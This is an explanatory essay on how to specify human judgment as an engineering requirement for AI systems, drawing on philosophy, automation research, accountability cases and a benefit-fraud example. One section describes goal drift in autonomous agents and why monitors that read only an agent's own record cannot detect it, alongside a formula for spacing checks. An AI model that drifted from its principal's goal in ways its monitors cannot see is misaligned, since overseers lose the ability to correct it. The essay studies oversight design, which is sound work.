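# Specifying human judgment as a design requirement for AI systems

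## What human judgment is and what a requirement is

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide which parts of a task the system does and which parts a person does. Legislators, companies and armed forces have adopted many policies that require AI systems to leave room for "human judgment", usually without specifying which judgment they mean. Specifying human judgment as a design requirement means stating which judgment is required, who makes it, on what evidence, and with what power to act on the result, in terms that an engineer can build to and an auditor can check. The idea of judgment used here comes from philosophy and the idea of a requirement from systems engineering. The subject also draws on several decades of research into how people work with automated machinery.

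### A benefit case

Suppose a woman receives a monthly benefit that depends on her income. She works shifts in a warehouse through a temporary-employment agency, earns 900 euros in March and 700 in April, and declares nothing on her form for either month. The benefit office's system compares claims with payroll records from the tax authority. It flags her claim with a score of 0.83, meaning that officers found fraud in 83 of every 100 past cases with similar records. An officer must now decide whether she committed fraud or made an honest mistake. She repays the excess either way, but if it was fraud, she also pays a penalty and loses the benefit for six months.

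Part of this is prediction, an estimate of an unknown fact from data. The system estimates that the payroll entries belong to this claimant and not to somebody with a similar name, and it estimates how a case like hers will turn out. Another part is rule application. Under the scheme, a claimant keeps the first 200 euros of earnings each month, and the benefit falls by 60 cents for every euro above that. The office therefore overpaid her by 0.6 × (700 + 500) = 720 euros, and anyone who does the sum correctly will get the same figure.

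It is harder to decide whether she hid the income. She declared some earnings correctly the year before, so she knew that earnings count. She called the office's helpline in early March, but the call log records only the length of the call, not its subject. The form covers income "from your employer", and someone sent to a warehouse by an agency may honestly not know who their employer is. She also left one letter unanswered. No rule of the scheme sets how much weight each fact should get, so the officer has to weigh them together and reach a view. From here on, "judgment" means weighing the considerations in a particular case when no rule or calculation settles the answer.

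The 0.83 is an estimate of what officers concluded about other people, so it carries over any mistakes those officers made. Whether the woman meant to deceive the office is a question of fact, and a better system might predict it directly. But even a perfect estimate of the probability that she meant to deceive would not settle how sure the office ought to be before it treats someone as a fraudster.

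### Four accounts of judgment

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), describes the understanding as the faculty of rules and judgment as the faculty of telling whether something falls under a rule. He argues that rules cannot fully replace judgment. Suppose the benefit office adds a second rule to help officers apply its fraud rule, saying that a failure to declare income is deliberate if the claimant knew that the income counted. An officer still has to tell whether this claimant "knew" in the relevant sense. A third rule might help, but somebody would have to apply that rule too, and so on. At some point a person has to see that the case fits. Kant concludes that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A physician, a judge or a statesman, he says, may learn many excellent rules and still blunder in using them, either because they lack natural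 judgment or because they have had too little practice with examples and real work. He thinks that examples sharpen judgment, but warns that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who lean on them come to use rules as formulas.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was troubled that users thought it was intelligent. He later wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). In a passage that Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, presents as a description of computers, Weizenbaum does not call a result "judgment" if logic alone produces it, because such a process could have only one outcome. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguishes deciding, which is computation and could eventually be programmed,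 from choosing, which comes from judgment and can take in emotions and other things that can't be quantified.

Weizenbaum's argument concerns what computers should be used for, rather than what they can do. He grants that they can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, though elsewhere he denies them the word "judgment", and that some of these may even be correct. He objects that computers would reach them on a basis no human being should accept. Berry quotes him as saying that the limits on computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". Berry's earlier article *The Limits of Computation* connects this position with Weizenbaum's belief that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. It is less clear how permanent he thought the limits were. He wrote that people have no way of making computers wise "now" and so ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand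 wisdom, whereas in Just Tech's summary computers will always lack wisdom and compassion. Yet he is unconditional in a remark that appears in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025): however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans".

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, contrasts judgment with reckoning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the calculation and pattern-finding at which computers excel. Judgment, for Smith, is dispassionate deliberation that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. The two differ in how a thinker relates to the world. A reckoning system works on a claimant's record, while a person with judgment understands that the record describes a real woman, that it may describe her wrongly, and that it matters to get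 her right. Smith treats judgment as an ideal, so people can fall short of it too, as an officer would who processed the file correctly without a thought for the claimant.

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the word a narrower and more exact meaning. They split a decision under uncertainty into prediction, which is estimating how likely each outcome is, and judgment, which is deciding what each outcome is worth. In the benefit case, let *p* be the probability that the woman hid the income on purpose, *b* the good of penalising a person who did, and *c* the harm of penalising a person who did not, both measured against imposing no penalty. An officer who wants the best expected result imposes the penalty when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the harm and the good are equal in size, the threshold is 0.5,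 and a claimant with *p* = 0.83 pays the penalty. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, the threshold is 0.9, and the same claimant does not pay, even though the prediction has not changed. The economists argue that cheaper prediction makes people who can supply these values more useful, because there are more predictions to act on.

These accounts locate judgment in different parts of a decision. If judgment is valuation, a minister could fix *c* at nine times *b* for every claimant, and officers would then only have to compare a score with 0.9. Kant's argument makes it doubtful that this would be enough, because somebody still has to notice when a case has a feature the minister never considered, such as a form that asks an agency worker about her "employer". A benefit office handles many cases that resemble one another and many that do not, and fixing the values in advance should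 work well for the first kind and badly for the second.

Writers disagree most sharply over whether a machine could have judgment. Kant did not discuss the question, and his regress of rules is less decisive than it may seem, because a machine-learning system learns from old cases to sort new ones without anybody writing the sorting rule. Kant thinks people also sharpen their judgment by practicing on cases. Smith maintained in 2019, before large language models came into wide use, that no existing system had judgment and that no approach then on offer would produce it, though he did not rule out that people might one day build a system that had it. Because his criterion is commitment rather than performance, better answers alone do not meet it, but this also makes it hard to say what evidence would. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb see no barrier in principle. They argue that a machine that observes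 enough human choices can learn to predict the judgment behind them, and that the practical limit is the small number of examples from unusual situations.

The philosopher James Moor treated the question as one for evidence. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions under fuzzy standards, such as which career to follow. When standards are clear, a record of right and wrong answers is enough to establish competence. As they become fuzzier, such a record is harder to compile, and the decision maker's reasons count for more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor acknowledged that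 experts disagreed about the right therapy in some cases, so the figure measures their acceptance more than correctness. Even so, it shows that people can assess a computer's competence at decisions that have no answer key, such as the one about the woman's intent.

Weizenbaum's claim is about what people ought to delegate to machines, so he could accept any result about what machines can do and still object to delegating a judgment. A designer can therefore reserve a judgment for a person without first settling what machines are capable of. A reserved judgment is one that a design assigns to a person; the system may inform it but not make it.

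### Judgment, decision, oversight, control and agency

AI policies often use these five words interchangeably. A design can provide any one of the things they describe but lack another, so a specification has to distinguish between them.

Moor distinguishes a narrow sense of "decision", which covers only the selection of a course of action, from a broad sense, which also includes the investigation and comparison leading up to it. Someone who picks a card in a card trick decides in the narrow sense. So does an officer who has ninety flagged claims to clear by five o'clock and confirms each one without opening the file. The office will record ninety human decisions, although nobody weighed the evidence for any of them. Even a decision in the broad sense need not involve judgment. Moor's example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked several moves ahead and used a polynomial to compare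 the resulting positions, so it chose by calculation. Judgment can also occur without a decision. A junior caseworker may weigh everything in the woman's file, conclude that she made a mistake, and pass a note to a panel that decides. In Moor's terms, the caseworker has the ability to decide but lacks the power, which depends on one's situation and authority. He points out that many people have the ability to make presidential decisions, though only one at a time has the power to make them.

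Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and being able to intervene in its operation. A supervisor who sees the daily number of flags double after a software update and suspends the system has overseen it well without judging any claimant's case. The officer with the woman's file judges one case with care, but he may not see the overall numbers or be able to stop the system.

Control is the power to determine what a system does. An engineer who lowers the system's flagging threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 controls how many people come under suspicion. He can do this without reading any files, and if he never checks the effect, he also exercises control without oversight. An officer may judge every claim she receives well but have no control over which claims reach her.

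*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (AutoPractices Project, 2026) defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system in its context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to affect how the system is used. Suppose the officer concludes, on good grounds, that the woman made an honest mistake, but the system sent out the penalty notice overnight and he has no authority to withdraw it. He has judged well, but he lacks the last part of agency because he can't act on his judgment. Judgment is one use of agency, and a person can have agency without using it this way. An officer with the full file, a free afternoon and the authority to cancel the penalty may still accept the score because he wants to go to lunch.

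### From principle to requirement

In engineering, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do or what properties it must have, and under what conditions. Buyers and builders use requirements to agree on what the builder will deliver, and most of the rules for writing them follow from that purpose. A good requirement has one meaning, covers one thing, is feasible, and is verifiable, meaning that someone can establish by inspection, analysis, demonstration or testing whether the finished system satisfies it. The acceptance test is the verification check that the parties agree on in advance.

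A principle states a value or an aim, such as "Decisions about benefits should respect human judgment." Two offices with opposite practices could both claim to follow it. Guidance advises people how to act but leaves them free to depart from the advice for good reason: "Officers should normally read the claimant's explanation before they look at the score." A requirement leaves no such freedom: "The system shall not issue a penalty notice until an authorised officer has recorded a finding of deliberate concealment and the reasons for it." A tester can check this requirement by submitting a case with no finding and trying to issue the notice. Technical standards conventionally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a reader who knows this can often tell at a glance how binding a document is.

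Engineers divide requirements into functional and quality requirements. A functional requirement states what the system does, as the rule about penalty notices does. A quality requirement, which many textbooks call non-functional, states how well the system does it, such as how quickly, reliably, securely or easily for its users. An example is "In at least nine trials out of ten, a trained officer shall find the claimant's own explanation within 30 seconds of opening the file", which a tester can check by timing a group of officers. Protecting a judgment usually requires both types. If the software blocks the notice until an officer records a finding, but puts the claimant's explanation four screens deep, officers will record findings without having read it.

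A judgment requirement is a testable statement in a specification that names a reserved judgment and the conditions under which a person makes it. It fixes the conditions and leaves the answer open, because judgment begins where rules leave off and a requirement is a kind of rule. An acceptance test can establish that the officer had the call log and the claimant's explanation in front of her, that she had time to read them, and that the penalty did not go out against her finding. It cannot establish that "honest mistake" is the right finding about the woman, because anyone who could write that test would not need the officer. It also cannot show that the officer weighed what she read, and every judgment requirement has this limit, however well drafted.

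Some of these conditions lie outside the software. If a manager allots an officer four minutes for a case, no interface can give her forty. Under EU law, the provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells the flagging system to the benefit office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The company can make sure that the claimant's explanation appears on the screen, but the office decides how many cases an officer handles in a day and whether she may overrule the score. A judgment requirement that binds only one of them will often fail because of what the other does. An office that builds such a system itself and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

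### Two older traditions

Engineers were deciding which tasks to leave to people before AI, and they call this function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of people and of the machines of the day. Machines were ahead in speed and force, routine repetition, deduction and computation, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. People were ahead in detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Several of the human advantages no longer hold clearly, and any design that assigns work by comparing present abilities can become outdated in the same way. Later researchers replaced the two lists with a scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation,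 from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In the middle of the scale the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next level it acts unless the person vetoes in time. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied such levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A level describes a person's place in the process but not whether that person weighs anything there, so the officer with ninety claims and the officer with one could work at the same level.

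Participatory design starts from the people who do the work. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the late 1970s. Computers had begun to take over work that needed training or craft, and were also moving into health care, where people questioned what automation would do to the quality of nursing. The unions feared that the new systems would replace workers or deskill them by taking away the work that kept their skills in practice. The researchers objected to the system perspective, in which technology is a structure that shapes and constrains what people do. They proposed a tool perspective, in which skilled workers control the technology as a resource. In their method, mutual learning, designers studied how the work was done while workers learned what the technology could offer. Participatory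 design overlaps with co-design, in which future users or affected people help make design decisions, but it also had a political aim, since its founders held that workers had a democratic right to shape the tools of their trade. The movement developed alongside the critique of expert systems in the early 1980s, when critics argued that no program could capture what a skilled practitioner knows.

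## Arguments for reserving a judgment for people

The critics of expert systems wanted to leave judgment with skilled workers because they thought programs would judge badly. That argument weakens as programs improve. Other writers give reasons that depend less on a machine's performance. They argue that an institution owes each person consideration of her own case, that somebody must answer for the institution's decisions, or that only people have the authority to set a system's goals. A designer who reserves a judgment for people should know which reason applies, because the reason determines who should judge and when.

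### Individual justice

The Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. By this he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He sets out the idea in an earlier article, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

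1. A decision maker owes each person a decision based on that person's own qualities and circumstances.
2. A machine-learning model gives the same output to everyone who shares the same recorded features, and it derives that output from earlier people who had those features.
3. The output therefore rests on facts about other people, however accurate it is.
4. A human decision maker can take in information that the model does not use, and can recognise mitigating circumstances.
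5. A human should therefore make the decision.

Binns traces the duty to Aristotle, who thought that one cannot make correct general statements about human behaviour. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied a similar idea to credit scoring. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), the tribunal found that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for assessing one applicant's creditworthiness.

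More data does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a second claimant has the same earnings as the woman in the benefit case, the same history of correct declarations and the same unanswered letter, so the system scores her 0.83 as well. She works directly for the warehouse, so the form's question about her "employer" could not have confused her. The system cannot separate the two women unless it records who employs them. Adding that field would separate them, but each would then join a smaller group of past claimants. Binns makes this point against individual fairness, a measure in computer science that requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In his view, it is still a form of group generalisation, with very small groups.

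One objection is that officers generalise too. An officer finds it plausible that agency work confused the claimant because the officer has met or heard of other confused agency workers. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, from whom Binns takes the term "particularised justice", is sceptical that anyone can decide without generalising. If generalising wrongs the claimant, having a person decide her case does not prevent that wrong.

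Binns's account suggests a reply, because he argues that individual assessment cannot be what computer scientists call a decision problem, a question with a yes-or-no answer for each of a fixed range of inputs. The officer who notices the wording of the form can give it weight even though nobody listed it as a consideration in advance and she may never have seen it before. This reply works well against the models Binns was writing about in 2019, which take fixed inputs, but less well against newer systems. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a paper on military targeting, Davidovic (2026) describes agents built on large language models that interpret unstructured reports and seek more evidence when they are unsure. Such an agent could read the form, notice the ambiguity and write to the claimant about it.

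The remaining argument is a moral claim that consideration by another person is part of what the office owes the person being judged. Binns cites the US Supreme Court's decision in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), which connects respect for each person's unique personality with the refusal to generalise. Good performance by a system will not persuade people who accept this claim to give it up. Those who reject it will see little reason to reserve the judgment for people once the system can read the whole file.

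A drawback of individual justice is that two officers who look closely at similar cases may reach different results, which violates another of Aristotle's maxims, that like cases should be treated alike. Binns also warns that institutions may apply human judgment unevenly. If officers read the files only of claimants who complain, people who write good letters will get individual justice, while everyone else will be judged by their score alone.

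### Responsibility

Accountability, in the definition by Mark Bovens that *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) adopts, is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum may ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For the woman with the penalty, the forum might be an appeal tribunal. The argument from responsibility is that a tribunal needs a person to question:

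1. When an institution harms someone, somebody must be able to answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it, and only someone who weighed those reasons can do so.
3. An AI system cannot answer, because it cannot bear blame or suffer consequences.
4. A person must therefore weigh the reasons in each case.

Without that person, the institution risks what Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. The operator could not fully predict what the system would do, so the usual conditions for holding him responsible are missing, and the machine cannot be held responsible instead. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technologies such as drone swarms, uses Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's classification of these gaps. The classification distinguishes cases in which nobody is to blame, cases in which nobody can explain the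 decision, whether morally or to the public, and cases in which nobody was in a position to prevent the harm. A human reviewer may close one gap and leave the others open. The tribunal can blame the officer who confirms ninety flagged claims by five o'clock, but she cannot explain her decisions and had no real chance to stop a bad one.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The paper's oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of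 the water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

Another of her cases is an Uber test car that was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; prosecutors never charged the company. Elish argues that control in these cases had spread across designers, managers and software, while responsibility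 had stayed with the nearest person. She does not claim that those people did nothing wrong; the safety driver, for example, was looking down before the crash.

Rules can create this position deliberately. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot was considered to have worked correctly because US certification standards, as Elish describes them, require only that it give the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under those standards, if an accident arises from the interaction between pilot and machine, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

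Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses and the public blamed the manufacturer instead of the technicians. The technicians' screens had indicated that no dose had been delivered, and investigators had already assigned the fault after months of inquiry by the time the accidents became widely known. Operators seem most exposed to blame when they can see enough of a failure to look responsible for it but not enough to correct it. A carelessly designed review step puts officers in that position.

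The crumple zone is therefore a serious objection to the argument that a person must be in the loop because somebody must answer for the decision. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls responsibility nominal when someone is responsible on paper but has no real authority to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, including some to freeze customers' accounts. Over eight hours, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book argues that her approval does not shift responsibility to her, because data-protection law keeps accountability with the organisation, though it notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between such an organisation and its reviewer. Its remedy is to fix an earlier step, where the agent relied on an inferred fact about a customer that it should not have used.

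A defender of the argument can reply that the crumple zone shows what happens when people do not judge, and that they should be given the time, evidence and power to do it properly. That is a fair reply, but the second premise is still open to objection, because institutions regularly answer for things that nobody in them weighed. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible, although no employee had judged anything. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defends the general principle, which it calls strict moral answerability, that whoever directs an AI agent owes an account of any harm within the scope of that role, even without fault or foresight. On this view, both the agent's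 user and its provider may be answerable for the same harm, so a shortage of responsible parties is unlikely, though the principle does not determine who pays compensation.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) disputes the third premise. It suggests that where an AI system has no identifiable owner, the law could treat the system itself as the party to sanction and make sure that sanctions are always possible. That might give creditors something to seize, but it would not give the woman an explanation. The proposal also would not apply to a benefit office's system, which has an identifiable owner.

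By itself, the need for an answerable party requires only an institution that cannot blame its software or its most junior employee, so a person need not judge every case. The argument is stronger when the affected person has a right to reasons. Air Canada could settle the matter by paying its passenger, but a benefit office that finds a claimant guilty of deliberate concealment must explain why it believes she did this, and a score of 0.83 for similar claims is not a reason to believe it of her.

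### Competence

One argument for reserving a judgment for people is that they handle context and unfamiliar cases better than machines do, and that whoever handles a decision better should make it. A designer can check both claims, which is an advantage over the arguments from justice and responsibility. However, the evidence favours people less than many policies assume.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects much of the evidence that human judgments vary when they ought to agree, which the book calls "noise". At one insurance company, underwriters separately priced the same set of cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. Where a correct answer exists, the mean squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of their bias plus the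 square of their noise. A system with the same average bias as the people it replaced, but no noise, would therefore have a lower mean squared error, even if it understood nothing about the people involved.

An office that cites its officers' skill as a reason for leaving a decision to them ought to know how often they disagree. One may object that the equation requires a correct value and that a judgment, in the sense used here, has none, so two careful officers could reasonably disagree about the woman's intent. But she would still have reason to complain if her penalty depended on which officer handled her file.

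Machines have meanwhile become much more capable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews comparisons between AI systems and human experts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the experts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a Google DeepMind system scored 28 out of 42 points. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language for it, and it needed days of computing. In 2025, another DeepMind system scored 35, working in plain language and within the human time limit. The review concludes that where AI has overtaken experts on a task, it has repeatedly taken only one or two years to rise from well below them.

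Proponents of reserving judgments for people discount several of the more striking results for AI. In one study, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of a set of difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists who could not search for information or ask colleagues, the cases were extreme, and the system's vendor conducted the study. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work products from 44 occupations, graders in 2025 still preferred the human expert's work in slightly more than half of the comparisons. Nearly all of these tests also use tasks with a specification and a way to mark the result, so they show much less about what AI can do when the difficulty lies in deciding which considerations count.

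Even so, lists of remaining human advantages have quickly become outdated. Margondai and colleagues list novel puzzles, citing a 2025 test called ARC-AGI-2 on which people succeeded in 62% of attempts and leading systems scored under 5% at its release. The best systems have since passed the human rate. Margondai and colleagues also list long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, at about 55 minutes. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its own tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. A benefit office needs a much higher success rate than half, and the tasks are mostly in software. But a policy written in 2025 that kept a task for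 people because machines could not work on anything for a whole day would already need revising.

A requirement for human judgment based only on competence therefore lasts only until AI systems become more competent than people, and nobody can say in advance when that will happen. Competence can then even become a reason to require the use of AI. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) defend the clinician's judgment against automation, yet they accept that a clinician who refuses without justification to use a tool proven to reduce errors is failing professionally.

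### Authority over goals

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that human judgment is a structural requirement of any autonomous system that serves human purposes, because even a perfectly competent system works towards a goal that somebody gave it. They support the claim with a mathematical result about monitoring and a formula for how often to check. They use "anchor" to mean a point where outside information or standards enter the system.

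The mathematical result concerns goal drift, in which a system pursues a different goal from the one it was given. For example, a coding agent might be told to update a particular online service that it can reach only through an alias, a name that another part of the network translates into an address. In one run, the alias leads to the right service. In another, someone has redirected it to a different service, but the agent receives the same messages. The agent's record, meaning all the inputs, states, outputs and logs it can read, is identical in both runs, but the agent is still working on what its principal asked for only in the first.

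If two runs leave the same record but only one has drifted, a monitor that reads only that record will give the same verdict on both, and one verdict must be wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record will not help, and neither will using a more intelligent one, because the proof makes no assumption about how the monitor works. The result applies only where such a pair of runs is possible, which Li and colleagues say a designer has to establish for each deployment. They also show that no algorithm can always decide correctly, for any system, from its description, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s. Some checking therefore has to happen while the system runs.

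The formula says how far apart the checks may be. Let *p* be the lowest probability that any one step is correct, given that the earlier steps were, and let *t* be the reliability that the designer wants for a segment, the run of steps between two checks. All *L* steps in a segment are correct with a probability of at least pᴸ, so the designer needs pᴸ ≥ t. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln *p* is negative, gives the longest permissible segment:

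L* = ⌊ln t / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If each step is 95% reliable, a target of 0.5 gives 13 steps, and raising the target to 0.9 reduces that to 2. If each step is 99% reliable, a target of 0.5 gives 68 steps.

These guarantees apply to single segments, but risk accumulates over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each 95% reliable, with a check every 13 steps, and each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it. The task then needs eight checks, and the probability that at least one of them leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.83%. In a real deployment, somebody has to measure the reliability of both the steps and the checks, which is not easy for work without a clear standard of correctness. The formula also doesn't specify *t*. A target of 0.5 guarantees only even odds that a segment is free of errors before the check, and whether that is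 acceptable depends on what an error would do to people.

The mathematics does not require the outside information to come from a person. In the coding example, an authenticated record of where the alias leads would separate the two runs, and a program could read it. Li and colleagues accept that sensors, reliable labels and automatic verifiers can all serve as anchors, and that a clearer goal or a more restricted environment can remove the ambiguity altogether. As systems become more reliable, *p* approaches 1 and the permissible distance between checks grows without limit. The result about the future also gives no reason to prefer people. An outside source that could answer every such question would have to do something no computer can, and Li and colleagues say it would take a separate argument to show that a human can do it.

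The requirement for a human rests on a normative argument instead:

1. A system that serves human purposes works to a standard, which somebody has to set and sometimes revise.
2. Setting or revising the standard takes authority, and no amount of knowledge or skill confers it.
3. Only people and their institutions hold that authority.
4. People must therefore keep the decision to set or revise the standard.

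The paper largely builds the third premise into its definitions. It considers only systems that serve human purposes, and defines the principal as the person or institution authorised to set the goal. It therefore does not refute the view that an AI system might one day hold authority of its own. The second premise is more persuasive. Even if a system could predict with 99% accuracy how a parliament would vote on a new benefit rule, its prediction would not be law. Whatever obligation people have to obey the rule comes from who made it and how, and an accurate prediction does not create that obligation.

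The most important objection to this argument is that people can delegate authority. A minister might allow the flagging system to adjust its own threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. Li and colleagues can reply that the minister set the range and can withdraw the permission, so the authority still comes from a person. This reply succeeds, but the argument reserves only a few decisions about goals for people and is compatible with a system that settles every individual claim. Li and colleagues also leave it to society to decide whether the principal's standard is legitimate.

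### Moving the judgment to design time

If a person can set the standard once and let a machine apply it, perhaps people can make other judgments in advance too. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* supports a limited version of this idea, holding that people must keep the right kinds of judgment but need not make every decision. With a drone swarm, they might decide the mission's purpose, its operational limits and the classifications that matter morally, and leave individual movements to the drones.

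In the benefit scheme, legislators have already decided how much of their earnings claimants may keep, and they did any weighing this involved years before the woman took her warehouse job. When the system computes an overpayment of 720 euros, their judgment fully explains the figure, and an officer who reconsidered it could only introduce a mistake.

Davidovic asks when this stops being true. She writes about using agents based on large language models to combine and interpret data in the "kill chain", the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it. International texts on the use of force call for human judgment in that sequence, and some allow it to be exercised before deployment. A critic might therefore say that an agent's developers and testers have already exercised it.

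She agrees that a human need not decide at every step. The usual purposes of human judgment are safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions, and she argues that all of them require at least that a human judgment be among the first things we would mention in explaining the outcome. The agents she has in mind divide an instruction into goals of their own, rearrange those goals as the situation changes, and interpret new information in light of what they remember. After enough of this, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains why an agent chose one target over another, and the human judgment is too far removed from the result to serve its purpose.

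A person who makes the final decision may still contribute little to the outcome if an AI agent selected and interpreted the options. Davidovic compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor did decide, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge. Davidovic concludes that some uses of these agents are incompatible with the demand for human judgment. She thinks a ban is unrealistic, so she recommends relying less on nominal human involvement and more on testing and technical limits.

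Her test is useful but imprecise, and she admits this when she calls how far is too far one of the most important questions in the debate. People also disagree about what explains an outcome. An engineer and a grieving relative may name different causes, and both may be right. But she does identify interpretation as the feature that separates the targeting agent from the benefit formula. When a system applies a fixed rule, the result reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the rule, but it reflects much less of the author's judgment when the system decides what an instruction means in circumstances the author did not foresee.

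Some clinical judgments depend on facts that an AI system's developers cannot weigh in advance. Omeljančiuk and colleagues build on the work of the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, for whom clinical judgment answers three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI already helps with diagnosis and treatment options. But deciding what should be done also depends on the patient's values and circumstances, which nobody knows until she arrives. Two patients with the same tumour and the same odds may want different things, because one hopes to attend a wedding in June and the other wants above all to avoid hospital. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also decline to base their account on a list of ethical principles, partly because developers might build such a list into an algorithm that later overrules the clinician.

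They go further and claim that AI can never take on this judgment, because it has no consciousness and cannot respond to suffering in a face-to-face meeting. Many philosophers would dispute parts of that, and a system could at least ask the patient what she wants. The point about timing holds even if they are wrong about AI. If a decision depends on facts or values that appear only in the particular case, a human or machine has to weigh them during that case. When a design reserves a judgment for a person for this reason, the designers cannot make that judgment in advance.

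### Which requirement each argument supports

Individual justice supports requiring human judgment in each case. Before the benefit office penalises anyone for concealment, an officer has to consider the claimant's own account and be free to look beyond the fields the system uses. Because this duty is owed to everyone equally, the requirement has to cover every claimant who faces the penalty, including those who never complain.

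The argument from responsibility requires the office to name a person who is responsible for a penalty and has the evidence, time and authority to withhold it. If claimants have a right to reasons, a person must also weigh the case and record those reasons. A human reviewer may be unnecessary when compensation is enough, as it was for Air Canada's passenger, provided the requirement binds the institution.

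The argument that people judge better than the system supports a conditional requirement, with a measurement and a review date. For example, an office could have its officers decide a certain class of claims until the system does at least as well in a blind comparison that also records how often the officers disagree with one another. Once the system passes, the office should let the requirement lapse or justify it on other grounds.

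Authority over goals implies control over changes. The system may not redefine concealment, or move its threshold outside the permitted range, without the responsible official's approval. Such approvals are rare and are given by senior people, so the requirement does not ensure that anyone reads the woman's file.

One clause can rest on several of these grounds. A rule that an officer must record a finding before the office issues a penalty might protect the claimant's standing as an individual, give a tribunal someone to question, and guard against the system's mistakes. If the office lists these grounds beside the clause, a team revising the specification after the system improves will know that only the last ground has weakened.

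## Writing a judgment into a specification

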